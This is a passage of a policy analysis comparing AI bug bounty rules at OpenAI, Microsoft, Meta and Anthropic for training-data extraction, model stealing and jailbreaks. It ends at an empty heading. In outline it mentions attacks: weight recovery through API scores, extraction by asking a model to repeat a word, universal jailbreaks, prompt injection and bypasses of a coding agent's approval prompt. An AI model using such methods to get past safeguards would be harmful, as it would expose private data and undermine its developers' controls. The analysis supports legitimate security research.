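OpenAI will also consider flaws outside the three categories, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." In 2023 it excluded all model safety issues on the grounds that they lacked a discrete fix, but a researcher can now argue that a particular finding has one.

The old exclusion still applies, however. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a paper on attacks that feed malicious instructions to AI agents, reproduces a reply that OpenAI sent through Bugcrowd on May 6, 2026. The reply repeats the 2023 rule on prompts and responses almost word for word and applies it to both the security and the safety program. Yet such an attack seems close to what the agentic category describes. OpenAI may have concluded that the report didn't show a reliable hijack of one of its own agents, but it gave no such reason in its one-sentence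 reply.

OpenAI may move a report from one program to the other "depending on scope and ownership." A researcher who picks the wrong form can therefore still earn a reward, but the move can change the amount. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can earn a base reward of $30,000 as a security report and at most $7,500 as a safety report. Pogorelec's account of the November increase mentions only the security program. Quinn found that OpenAI had paid for two reports in the first few days of the safety program, at an average of $500.

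### Whether weights count as proprietary information

OpenAI's announcement has no category called model theft. The closest is the proprietary information category, which has two items. The first covers model outputs that give away proprietary details connected with reasoning, and the second covers "vulnerabilities" that reveal any other proprietary information belonging to OpenAI.

OpenAI's reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and ChatGPT normally shows users only a summary of it. A prompt that made the model print the full text would presumably qualify under the first item. OpenAI doesn't explain why it singles this out, but the text is useful to anyone who wants to distill the model, since a copy can learn more from worked solutions than from answers alone. The leak would consist entirely of a model's response, so this item must override the general exclusion of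 content, or hardly any report could qualify under it.

A researcher may have trouble knowing whether she has found such a leak, because a model can invent plausible reasoning just as it can invent facts. Only OpenAI can compare the output with what the model actually wrote before answering.

Recovered weights don't fit the item on reasoning, because an attacker calculates them from the scores in many API responses and no single response reveals them. They fit the item on other proprietary information much better. The weights of OpenAI's commercial models are surely proprietary, and unlike Google, OpenAI doesn't require the parameters to be complete. One layer could count, and so could the model's width or any other architectural detail that OpenAI keeps secret.

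It is unclear whether the attack by Carlini and colleagues exploited a "vulnerability," because they sent the API valid requests and received the kind of answers it was built to give. OpenAI could call the leak a flaw in the API's design, which the program accepts, or agree with Finlayson and colleagues that it is a feature. A report of the attack would have little trouble meeting the requirements for consistent results and a clear remedy, since the calculation works reliably and the researcher can recommend a specific restriction on the API. Material harm is harder to show, because knowing the model's width would hardly help a thief, whereas a complete set of weights would let him run the model without OpenAI's safeguards.

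A report of weight recovery therefore has a fair chance of being accepted under OpenAI's rules, and a better chance than under Google's, but a researcher would have to submit it to find out. Other companies tend to be clearer when they address the subject. Piao and colleagues found that 90% of the policies that mention model extraction accept it.

Copying weight files is a simpler case. A researcher who can reach the files through a badly configured server has access to data beyond her permissions, and OpenAI sends reports of such access to its security program. She could earn $100,000 before bonuses if OpenAI judged the flaw exceptional. That is 20 times Google's base reward for model theft, although Google's cloud program may pay more for the same kind of flaw.

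Neither OpenAI program lists distillation, but the category for account and platform integrity covers some of the flaws that make it practical. Training an imitation requires a great many answers from the original model, so someone attempting it may want to automate queries, open accounts in bulk and return after a ban. OpenAI pays for flaws in the controls meant to prevent this. Google's AI program has no comparable category.

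### No clear place for memorized data

OpenAI's announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty doesn't mention memorization or training data. The more detailed descriptions of the Bugcrowd rules by SecurityWeek, ITPro and Quinn don't report a category for them either. The researcher with the stranger's address therefore has to submit her report under a category meant for something else.

OpenAI's data exfiltration category fits training-data extraction even less well than Google's category of the same name. OpenAI describes exfiltration as the result of hijacking a victim's agent, but a chatbot can recite its training data without anyone hijacking an agent.

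A researcher could instead argue that the training data is proprietary because OpenAI doesn't publish it. This argument is stronger for an example that OpenAI's staff wrote to teach the model a skill, since that example belongs to the company. It is weaker for a private person's address, which doesn't become OpenAI's property when the company collects it. On a literal reading, a researcher therefore has a better chance of being paid for exposing OpenAI's own material than for exposing someone's personal information.

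Her best option is probably the case-by-case clause. The leak harms someone directly, though possibly not a "user," and OpenAI may be able to filter out a particular extraction method. The 2023 attack that made ChatGPT recite training data, for instance, relied on telling it to repeat a word forever, an unusual request that is easy to recognize. A general finding that the model has memorized a lot of private text has no such fix, and OpenAI could reject it as a request for a product improvement.

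Reproducibility is another obstacle. The 50% threshold appears only in the rule on hijacked agents, but OpenAI wants every safety report to be consistently reproducible, and a passage that appears on only 1% of tries doesn't look consistent. A researcher would do well to present a run of several hundred queries as the attack, because an analyst who repeats the whole run will almost always see the passage.

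Her case is weaker if the address is on the public web. OpenAI won't pay, for example, for a jailbreak that returns information "easily findable via search engines." An analyst could apply the same standard to extracted text, which would have much the same result as Google's old distinction between public and non-public data.

OpenAI might also decide that the report belongs in the security program, where she would again have to show a security impact beyond the content of the response.

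### The biology bounties

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in biology, through private programs that researchers join by application or invitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry safety questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could earn $10,000. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a later biology bounty into an ongoing program for GPT-5.6 and future models and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement, which in 2025 covered every prompt, output, finding and message.

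Like an ordinary jailbreak, a universal jailbreak isn't a discrete bug, and fixing it may take just as much research. But OpenAI can easily judge a submission by checking whether the prompt gets all ten answers. OpenAI also chooses the participants, so it doesn't have to sort through a flood of complaints about rude language. This suggests that the lack of a discrete fix was never a complete reason for refusing to pay for reports about model behavior, since OpenAI can design a test that makes the reports manageable when it considers the risk serious enough.

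It could do something similar for memorization, such as planting invented personal records in the training data and paying anyone who extracted one. A match would be easy to confirm, and the test wouldn't expose any real person's data.

### Confidentiality and the public record

Under the 2023 rules, researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized its release. SiliconANGLE reported that the team aimed to do so within 90 days of receiving a report, while TechTarget described the program as forbidding public disclosure altogether. The two accounts are compatible, because researchers couldn't publish without permission and the 90 days was only a target. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, called the confidentiality requirement "shortsighted" and argued that the public should know about any flaw OpenAI chooses not to fix.

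OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on November 20, 2025, is a few paragraphs long and refers researchers to Bugcrowd for the detailed rules. OpenAI also invites encrypted reports of security incidents and requires people to share this information "unconditionally," a word it doesn't define. This seems to mean that reporters can't make payment or a publication date a condition of handing over the details. They could presumably still tell OpenAI when they plan to publish, though the policy doesn't address this.

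On the same day, OpenAI published a policy on CVE identifiers, the numbers used to track publicly known security flaws. OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep the details of a flaw private while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or a "sufficient mitigation," it will work out a disclosure timeline with the researcher. The policy sets no deadline for the fix or mitigation. If OpenAI applied these terms to a passage that its model had memorized, it would have to decide whether an output filter was sufficient or whether the researcher should wait for a model that had never learned the passage.

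OpenAI might not apply them at all, because the policy excludes model behavior and content, including jailbreaks and false answers. It also generally won't reserve a CVE identifier for a flaw on its own servers. It assigns these identifiers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, such as desktop applications.

Leaving out server-side flaws is defensible, because CVE records help people find out which software they need to update, and nobody outside OpenAI can update ChatGPT's servers. But a public record would also be useful to a person whose phone number came out of a model, who might want to change it, and to researchers, who would want to check whether a leak had returned in a later version.

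Neither finding would normally receive an identifier. Weight recovery through the API exploits a system on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could classify recited training data as either model content or another server-side flaw. The company will credit researchers on request in any advisory or release notes it publishes, but it doesn't promise to publish any for flaws like these. It could therefore accept the report about the stranger's address, pay for it and block the passage, and there might be no public record that the model had produced it.

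## Microsoft and Meta: programs that name the attacks

Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft has a category for findings like the stranger's address recovered from training data. In August 2023, two months before Google published its AI criteria, Microsoft added training-data reconstruction, membership inference and model stealing to the types of security flaw it recognizes. In 2024, Meta asked researchers to report training data extracted from its language models. Microsoft assigns each attack a severity and a bounty amount, whereas Meta covers the subject in one sentence and specifies no amount.

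### Inferential information disclosure

Microsoft calls this group of flaws "inferential information disclosure." Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) explains that an ordinary disclosure flaw reveals data directly, while an inferential one lets an attacker work something out about the data by using the model. For example, calculating a model's weights from its answers exploits an inferential flaw, whereas copying the weight files from a badly configured storage account exploits an ordinary one.

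Microsoft rates flaws as critical, important, moderate or low. In its current AI classification, the rating depends on the attack and on the sensitivity of the data:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Highly confidential or confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Training-data reconstruction | The content of individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
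| Attribute inference | Missing details of a partly known training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Membership inference | Whether particular records were in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | Sensitive facts about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |

Property inference reveals information about a group. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, an outsider might work out what share of the patients had been treated for addiction without learning anything about a particular patient. In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows a particular patient's name and age might use the model to work out her diagnosis.

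The same harm can get two ratings, depending on how it is classified. Showing that a patient was in the rare-disease study is rated moderate as membership inference. But because it reveals the diagnosis, it is arguably also attribute inference, which is rated important. A researcher would do well to describe such a finding by what it reveals about the patient.

Microsoft takes the sensitivity levels from its classification for online services. Customer data and payment data are highly confidential, and secret source code is confidential. General data is business information not meant for the public, such as a zip code that isn't tied to a person. Public data is "designed for public consumption," like a published financial report.

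These levels suit a company's own files better than the mixture of text in a language model's training data. Microsoft defines the two confidential levels by the harm that disclosure would do to the business, but the stranger whose address the chatbot revealed may have no connection with Microsoft. If the address came from a customer record, the finding should be rated important. If it came from an old web page, an analyst would probably call it public and rate the finding low, much as Google's 2023 criteria excluded public data. A stolen database posted online is harder to classify. It is publicly available, but nobody designed it for public consumption, so a researcher has a better argument that the data isn't public under Microsoft's definition than under Google's undefined "non-public."

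Microsoft also requires the attack to reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy," without saying what level is sufficient. This is a serious obstacle for membership inference against language models, because the strong attack that Hayes and Shumailov tested performed so poorly. For reconstruction, Microsoft's example is a "sufficiently accurate copy" of a record, which the attacker couldn't have made without access to the model. Unlike Google's 2023 definition, this doesn't require a word-for-word copy, so a close likeness produced by model inversion might qualify. The access condition rules out lucky guesses and perhaps anything a search engine can find.

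The table doesn't account for the number of records, so a method that recovers thousands of customer records is rated important, the same as a method that recovers one. Microsoft treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which gives an analyst some room to distinguish the two. Microsoft doesn't explain why it lists only the theft of a confidential model as critical, ranking the loss of its own weights above the exposure of its customers' records.

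### Partial copies and imitations

Microsoft defines model stealing as inferring or extracting "the architecture or weights" of a trained model. Unlike Google, it doesn't require the weights to be complete. The attack by Carlini and colleagues fits this definition well because it finds the model's width and recovers its last layer.

It is less clear whether distillation counts. Microsoft's definition requires architecture or weights, but its example of model stealing is an attacker who creates "a functionally equivalent copy" of a model using only its responses. Distillation also copies a model's behavior, though a distilled model will rarely match the original's output for every input, as strict functional equivalence requires. A researcher with a very close imitation could cite the example, but an analyst could still reject the report under the definition because Microsoft offers its examples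 for reference only.

The larger difficulty is finding a product where these rules apply. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on October 20, 2026, covers its consumer chatbot in browsers, Windows, mobile apps, WhatsApp and Telegram. The weight-recovery attack requires raising the score of a particular token, which chat interfaces don't normally allow. Under the program's rules, researchers are to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI.

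Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so this exclusion could remove much of what the category seems to cover. If an OpenAI model had memorized the stranger's address, the researcher would have to take her report to a company whose programs list no category for it. She may not know which model produced the answer. The rules also don't address leaks of Microsoft's own data from an OpenAI model that Microsoft has further trained on it. Only Microsoft could remove the leaked passage from that training set, so it would make sense for Microsoft to accept the report.

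### From $15,000 to $8,000

Microsoft (2023) launched its AI bounty in October 2023, starting with the AI features of its search engine, Bing, and offering up to $15,000. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* lists among the eligible findings a prompt that gets Bing's chatbot to reveal confidential information held in its weights, which is close to a description of training-data extraction. According to the reward table in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*, inferential information disclosure could earn the full $15,000 if critical and $6,000 if important. Moderate flaws earned nothing, so if Microsoft rated membership inference then as it does now, the program named that attack but would not have paid for it.

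Microsoft raised its rewards on November 19, 2024, and by early 2025 the program's maximum was $30,000. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* announced payments of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws. According to eWeek, Microsoft's examples of these newly eligible flaws included working out whether specific records were in the training data (membership inference) and what proportion of the data belonged to a sensitive class (property inference).

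The $30,000 and $5,000 figures were maximums for the whole program, which by then also covered ordinary web flaws. Techzine reported that the number of flaw types had grown from three to 14, and gave code injection and model manipulation (tampering with a model during training) as examples of the best-paid. The rewards for inferential information disclosure are now much lower in Copilot, though not everywhere at Microsoft:

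| Program and date of rules | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, October 2023 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Copilot, April 2026 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Copilot, October 2026 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, October 2026 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* confirms the $8,000 maximum, a cut of nearly half from the Bing program. The cut may have been larger, because Microsoft raised the program's rewards in November 2024, when it still covered only three types of flaw. The increase therefore probably applied to this type and may have raised its maximum to $30,000. Microsoft changed the award table on May 16, 2025, but its revision history doesn't describe the change, so it's unclear when the cut was made. The current rules are still better than the 2023 rules for a researcher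 with a moderate finding.

In October 2026 Microsoft also changed how it pays for weaker reports. Under the April rules, a critical flaw in this category earned $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000, depending on the quality of the report. Now a complete report earns $8,000 and an incomplete one $800. This could hurt researchers who study memorization if Microsoft counts a report as incomplete for lacking proof that the extracted passage came from the training data.

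The Copilot program pays up to $12,000 for a critical ordinary disclosure flaw, more than it pays for inferential disclosure. A researcher who found confidential weight files in an open storage account could therefore earn 50% more than one who calculated the same weights from a model's answers. The difference is hard to justify by the harm, since a thief would get the same model either way. Microsoft may consider the storage flaw more urgent because it takes less skill to exploit.

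Microsoft reverses this order for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, its business applications and the tools for building them. There, an inferential flaw can earn $30,000 and an ordinary disclosure $12,000. Microsoft adds 50% for a flaw rated important that crosses from one customer organization's data to another's, and 100% for one rated critical. If a model trained on one company's confidential records reproduced them for a user at another company, the award could reach $30,000, compared with $4,000 for an equally serious leak in Copilot. Microsoft doesn't explain the gap, which may exist partly because business customers trust these products with confidential records.

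However, the business program pays less for minor findings and incomplete reports. It pays nothing for moderate flaws, so membership inference earns $1,000 in consumer Copilot but nothing in Dynamics. In December 2025, Microsoft still offered $12,000 for a low-quality report of a critical inferential flaw in its business products. It now pays $3,000 for an incomplete report.

From February 17 to March 18, 2026, Microsoft ran a separate bounty for its workplace version of Copilot, open to participants in a hacking event. It offered a top reward of $8,000 for inferential disclosure and nothing for moderate flaws.

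### One report from finding to payment

Suppose the researcher finds the stranger's address in an answer from Copilot. She can't know it, but the address comes from a customer-service record that Microsoft used to train one of its own models.

She should work from a personal test account, ideally with "MSOBB" in its name so that Microsoft can recognize it as a researcher's. She repeats the prompt in fresh conversations with no files attached and counts how often the address appears. In the conversation she wants to report, she types "/id" to get its identification number. She then submits a report through the Microsoft Security Response Center's online portal, choosing "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs" as the product. In it she gives the identification number, the steps and the success rate, and explains how an attacker could use the method.

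Microsoft confirms receipt of the report by email. Case managers and engineers then try to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity, which typically takes about two weeks. At this point, somebody with access to the training data would need to search it for the record. If they find it, the flaw is easy to classify as important, because it allows someone to reconstruct customer data, which is highly confidential.

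The bounty team then decides whether the report qualifies for an award. A complete report would earn $4,000 and an incomplete one $400. If she had shown only that the customer's record was in the training data, she could have earned $1,000. If the analysts decided that the address was public, she would get nothing.

The team could also reject her report because the problem is too familiar. Microsoft excludes flaws already known to the wider security community, as well as whole categories of flaw for which it is working on broad mitigations. Researchers have known for years that language models memorize text, so a report that only demonstrates memorization could be rejected under either exclusion. She has a better chance if she presents a new and specific method of extracting private records.

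If the report qualifies, the researcher registers with a payment provider and completes a tax form within 30 days of learning that Microsoft has validated her finding. Microsoft prefers to pay through the bounty platform Intigriti, which doesn't see the details of the flaw. If she thinks the severity or the amount is wrong, she has 30 days to ask for one re-review, and Microsoft's decision is final.

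Microsoft may pay a researcher before it fixes the flaw she reported, but she must keep the flaw confidential until Microsoft tells her it is fixed. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, with terms updated on November 20, 2026, forbid her to disclose it even in a paper under review or a conference submission. After the fix, she can describe the research in general terms but must withhold exploit code and other details useful to attackers for another 30 days.

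These terms are awkward for academic work on memorization, where the fix may be partial or take months. Microsoft decides when the flaw is fixed and, like OpenAI, doesn't say whether an output filter would be enough. A researcher who sets a deadline for the fix loses eligibility for a bounty, which is hard to reconcile with the usual 90-day deadline. Microsoft says disclosure under its coordinated disclosure policy isn't a prohibited threat, but a researcher who names a publication date could still lose $4,000.

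### Reports of unwanted behavior

Microsoft pays nothing for a jailbreak that affects only the person typing it. It classifies prompt injection by the result. An attack that steals another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click on something. An attack that only changes what the model writes is a content issue. Microsoft accepts reports of these through the same portal, under the heading "AI derived harm," but excludes them from the bounty.

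Microsoft has also stopped accepting extraction of a product's hidden instructions as a security flaw. In 2023, MSPoweruser listed revealing Bing's "internal workings and prompts" among the eligible findings, but the current classification excludes prompt extraction, however sensitive the prompt. Getting a model to reveal another user's confidential input does count as an important flaw. The researcher with the stranger's address might still have a valid report if the address came from someone else's conversation. That report would belong to the same category and earn the same $4,000.

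### Meta's one sentence

Meta opened its generative AI features to bounty researchers in 2023 and clarified the scope the following year. Meta (2025) said it now welcomed reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its large language models, including extraction of training data "through tactics like model inversion or extraction attacks." Meta's scope page has almost the same wording, except that it covers being able to "leak or extract" training data.

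On its face, this is the broadest rule on training data so far. Meta doesn't require a verbatim copy, or that the data be private or sensitive. Because it names model inversion, an approximate reconstruction may be enough. But the finding has to be an "integral" privacy or security issue, a term Meta doesn't define. It probably means the problem must lie in the model itself and be more than a curiosity. The rule doesn't mention membership inference, though a researcher could argue that revealing a patient's presence in a medical dataset is a privacy issue.

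On the same page, Meta lists seeing somebody's public information among the things it doesn't consider flaws. For Facebook, this means a person's name, username, gender, profile picture and anything they have shared publicly. An analyst could use this exclusion to reject a report that a model recited a public Facebook post. The exclusion doesn't cover an address from elsewhere on the web, so a researcher who extracted one would have a reasonable case. She would still need to convince Meta that the leak creates a real risk, because Meta sets rewards by risk, impact and the number of people affected.

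Meta's other exclusions include spam, social engineering and denial-of-service attacks. Meta doesn't mention jailbreaks, but it closes reports that don't describe a security or privacy problem, so it would probably close a report of an ordinary jailbreak. A jailbreak used to extract private training data should be judged by the data it exposes.

Meta's testing rules can also restrict extraction attacks. If a test account won't reproduce the problem, researchers may use a real account they are authorized to use, but not for automated testing, so a script that sends thousands of prompts should run from a test account. Researchers must ask Meta before doing anything the terms don't address, and a large extraction experiment seems a good reason to ask.

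If Meta pays a bounty, the minimum is $500, and the scope page lists no separate rewards for language-model flaws. The closest comparison may be Meta's guidelines for its advertising tools, which cap the base payment at $30,000 for a flaw that reveals personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, of people in an advertiser's audience. Meta reduces the payment if the attack needs special conditions or the victim's help. Extraction from a model could expose the same kinds of details, but Meta doesn't say that it would apply the advertising guidelines to a model.

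### Model theft when anyone can download the model

Meta's scope page doesn't mention model theft. There is little to steal from the Llama models that Meta has released openly, because anyone can download the weights and see the architecture. Recovering a layer through queries would yield a worse version of what is already available. Someone could still break the license, for instance by using the model for a forbidden purpose, but that is a legal dispute that Meta's engineers couldn't prevent by fixing a flaw.

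The omission matters more for any model that Meta keeps on its own servers, including a model it hasn't yet released or a private version trained further for its products. If a security hole exposed the model's weight files, Meta's general rules would cover it as an infrastructure vulnerability. The rules don't clearly cover model stealing through queries. A researcher could argue that it is an integral security issue, since Meta gives training-data extraction only as an example of what it wants. But Meta hasn't said how complete a copy would have to be, or whether it considers distillation a security issue.

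Open weights also make it easier to study memorization. A researcher can run the model on her own computer and see the probability of every token, without querying Meta's servers or needing permission to test them. Cooper and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B this way. Fixing what a researcher finds is harder, because Meta can't alter copies that people have already downloaded.

It's uncertain whether a leak found only in a downloaded model would earn a bounty. The sentence on extraction refers to "Meta's large language models," which should cover Llama, but the page's list of eligible products includes the meta.ai website and no downloadable models. A researcher could strengthen her report by showing that the website's chatbot outputs the same passage. A report about a memorized novel could also be rejected because exposing a published book isn't obviously a privacy or security problem.

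### When public data is worth a bounty

Since 2021 Meta has also offered rewards for reports about scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. It began with a private program that paid its higher-ranked researchers for finding ways around limits on collecting data at a larger scale than a product is meant to allow. At the same time it began rewarding reports of unprotected or public datasets containing at least 100,000 unique Facebook user records with details such as phone numbers, home addresses or political affiliations. The dataset has to be new to Meta, which then tries to have it removed or considers legal action.

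This second offer suggests that exposing public data can do harm. The records may already be available to anyone who knows where to look, but Meta still considers them worth finding and taking down. A list of 100,000 phone numbers is far more useful to a fraudster than the same numbers scattered over 100,000 pages. A dataset on an obscure server also becomes more dangerous once somebody copies it to a popular forum, where more people can find it.

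A language model can similarly increase the harm by giving out an address after the original page has disappeared, or by letting someone ask for a person's details by name without searching for the page. Companies therefore have some reason to care about memorized public data, which Google's 2023 criteria excluded and Microsoft rates low.

The comparison is limited because a scraped dataset contains complete, easily searched records, while a model usually reproduces only some of its training data and may mix it with invented details. A chatbot reciting one address that any search engine would find adds little to the danger. Under Meta's rules, seeing one person's public profile isn't a flaw, but a way to collect profiles beyond the intended limits can be. A sensible rule for models might likewise ignore single public facts and accept reports of methods that reliably extract personal details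 about large numbers of people. The rules at Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta don't make this distinction for training data.

Meta rewards reports of scraped datasets with donations to charities the researchers choose, because a cash payment might encourage someone to scrape data and then report it. A bounty for extracted training data carries a similar risk if the reward grows with the number of records collected. A company could reduce this risk by paying for the extraction method and asking for only a small sample of the output.

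### What the two companies have disclosed

Neither Microsoft nor Meta appears to have disclosed a payment for training-data extraction or model stealing. Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports of all kinds between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The average was about $7,900 per report, almost as much as the Copilot program's standard maximum reward for reporting a way to steal a confidential model.

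Meta paid more than $2.3 million for nearly 600 valid reports in 2024, an average of a little under $4,000 each. It said it had received "several impactful reports" about its generative AI tools, but didn't say whether any involved training data or what it had paid for them.

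## Anthropic: infrastructure flaws in public, model behavior by invitation or email

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, opened its security bounty to everyone on May 7, 2026. Until then, the public could report security flaws only through an unpaid vulnerability disclosure program, while invited researchers could earn money in private programs on HackerOne. The public bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks, but mostly through separate programs for people it selects. The public rules don't mention memorized training data or model stealing.

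### The public bounty

Under its May 7 rules, still in force in mid-June, Anthropic wants a working proof of concept and steps its staff can reproduce. It pays only the first person to report a flaw and pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. If those rules applied to memorization, a researcher who extracted a thousand passages with one method could expect a single payment.

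She might not get even that. While Anthropic works on a broad fix for ways to bypass the command-approval prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, it will probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. An analyst could likewise treat each newly extracted passage as another instance of a known problem.

The program excludes "issues related to model content and responses," including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email these to its "modelbugbounty" address, with enough detail for it to replicate the problem. Despite the address's name, the policy doesn't offer a bounty for these reports.

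Anthropic closed its old disclosure program on the day the bounty opened (Anthropic, 2026). Like the new policy, the old program excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses, but it also excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models," whatever the researcher found. Calculating a model's weights from its answers is adversarial testing, so the old program clearly excluded it. The new policy has a heading for red teaming, but the text under it excludes only content and responses. Anthropic may only have shortened the wording, but a researcher can now argue that an attack on a model is in scope if its result is something other than bad content.

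### Paying for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers for finding model safety issues when it announced a larger bounty in August 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics. It was most concerned about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Applicants needed experience in AI security or a record of finding jailbreaks, and those selected got access to an unreleased safety system.

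A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. One bounty tested a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters based on a written list of what Claude may and may not discuss. In that bounty, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten questions. Anthropic estimated that 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get those answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

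A fixed set of questions still leaves some room for judgment. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a February 2025 challenge on a demonstration version of the same model. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a single universal one. HackerOne reports that four teams earned a total of $55,000, and that one of them used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak.

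Anthropic (2025) raised its maximum reward to $25,000 in May 2025, for verified universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This bounty covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers from the 2024 program took part, and others with similar experience could apply. The bounty ended on May 18. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only program, initially on Claude Opus 4, with no stated end date. Anthropic chose the questions and the participants, as OpenAI did in its biology bounties.

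### The program for hacking jailbreaks

Anthropic set up its newest program after a jailbreak led it to suspend two of its models. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws.

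When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic announced a HackerOne program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch the main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It didn't mention a reward then or in its more detailed post in July.

In the July post, Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. It would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A method of extracting home addresses would probably score zero too, since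 it wouldn't improve anyone's ability to hack.

The last part of the score measures how easy a jailbreak is to obtain. A jailbreak that is already public gets full marks and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets none, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but if Anthropic ever based rewards on the scale, it would pay less for jailbreaks that researchers had kept confidential.

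### Memorized data

When Anthropic planned the 2024 bounty, it considered leaked personal data only as an example of what it didn't want. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, the company wouldn't accept a flaw in which a model revealed credit card information "in one specific, non-repeatable instance." The article doesn't explain whether the card details would have come from the training data.

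Even a repeatable leak probably wouldn't have qualified, because the bounty required a jailbreak that consistently produced many kinds of harmful output, and a method that produced only card numbers would be too narrow. A universal jailbreak might also have made the model output memorized text, but Anthropic would have been paying for the answers to its harmful questions.

The 2026 policy doesn't include even an example of this kind, so the researcher who found the stranger's address has to work out where her finding belongs. An analyst could easily call it a model content issue, because the address appears in a response and the exclusion is worded broadly enough to cover anything "related to" responses. The exclusion lists jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations only as examples.

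She could reply that the leak is a breach of confidentiality, since Anthropic begins the policy by calling the security of its systems and user data its top priority. If Claude had learned the address from one customer's conversation and recited it to another, it would clearly have exposed user data. The argument is weaker if the stranger never used Claude and the address came from a web page. In either case, the program is for flaws in "infrastructure and code," and a memorized passage is in the model's weights, which nobody wrote by hand and which may be working as intended.

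The finding may also fit neither description. The three excluded examples concern things the model got wrong or should have refused to write, whereas the address is accurate and the request for it may have been innocent. But if there is no faulty code to repair, the finding isn't an ordinary security flaw either. The policy leaves such cases to Anthropic's discretion.

The analyst would most likely treat the leaked address as content and send the researcher to the email address, because he sees an unwanted response and has an instruction for dealing with those. The researcher would have a better chance if she could trace the leak to a mistake in the software around the model. For example, Anthropic might have a filter for personal details that stops working when the user asks for the answer in a particular format.

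Collecting the evidence could also break the testing rules. Researchers must not deliberately access information stored on Anthropic's systems or "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" any data they collect. The address first appeared by accident, but running the prompt another 300 times to measure how often it appears would be deliberate, as would keeping the results. Anthropic probably wrote these rules with customer databases in mind, but they have no exception for a model's output. The policy lists a contact for questions about whether research is allowed, and she should ask before running a large test.

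### Model stealing and the weight files

The content exclusion fits poorly with the weight-recovery attack by Carlini and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the content of any single response. If Anthropic's API exposed enough information for such an attack, a researcher could reasonably report it as a flaw in the API's code. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could answer that the API was working as designed. It could also object to the method, because the attack requires many queries and researchers are supposed to avoid tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic" under its guidelines.

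A report about distillation is less likely to qualify, since distillation doesn't require a flaw. The closest thing to a valid report might concern usage limits. Anthropic excludes problems with rate limits on "non-authenticated endpoints," the parts of a service that people can reach without identifying themselves, but not on the parts that require an account. A bug that let a paying customer collect far more answers than the limits allow might therefore qualify, although the report would be about the limits and not the copied model.

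A badly configured server that exposed Anthropic's weight files would be in scope. The policy excludes compromises that involve an insider, physical intrusion or social engineering, all of which a thief might try. A researcher who found an exposed server would have to stop as soon as she could show that the files were accessible. A list of file names would be safer evidence than a copy of even one file.

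Her payment could depend on whose software was at fault. If Anthropic has to arrange for another company to fix a flaw, the policy provides for a $100 bounty, at Anthropic's discretion. Read literally, the policy would set the same bounty even if a supplier's mistake exposed the weights of Anthropic's best model. Anthropic would have good reason to pay more then, but the researcher couldn't count on it.

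### Permission to publish

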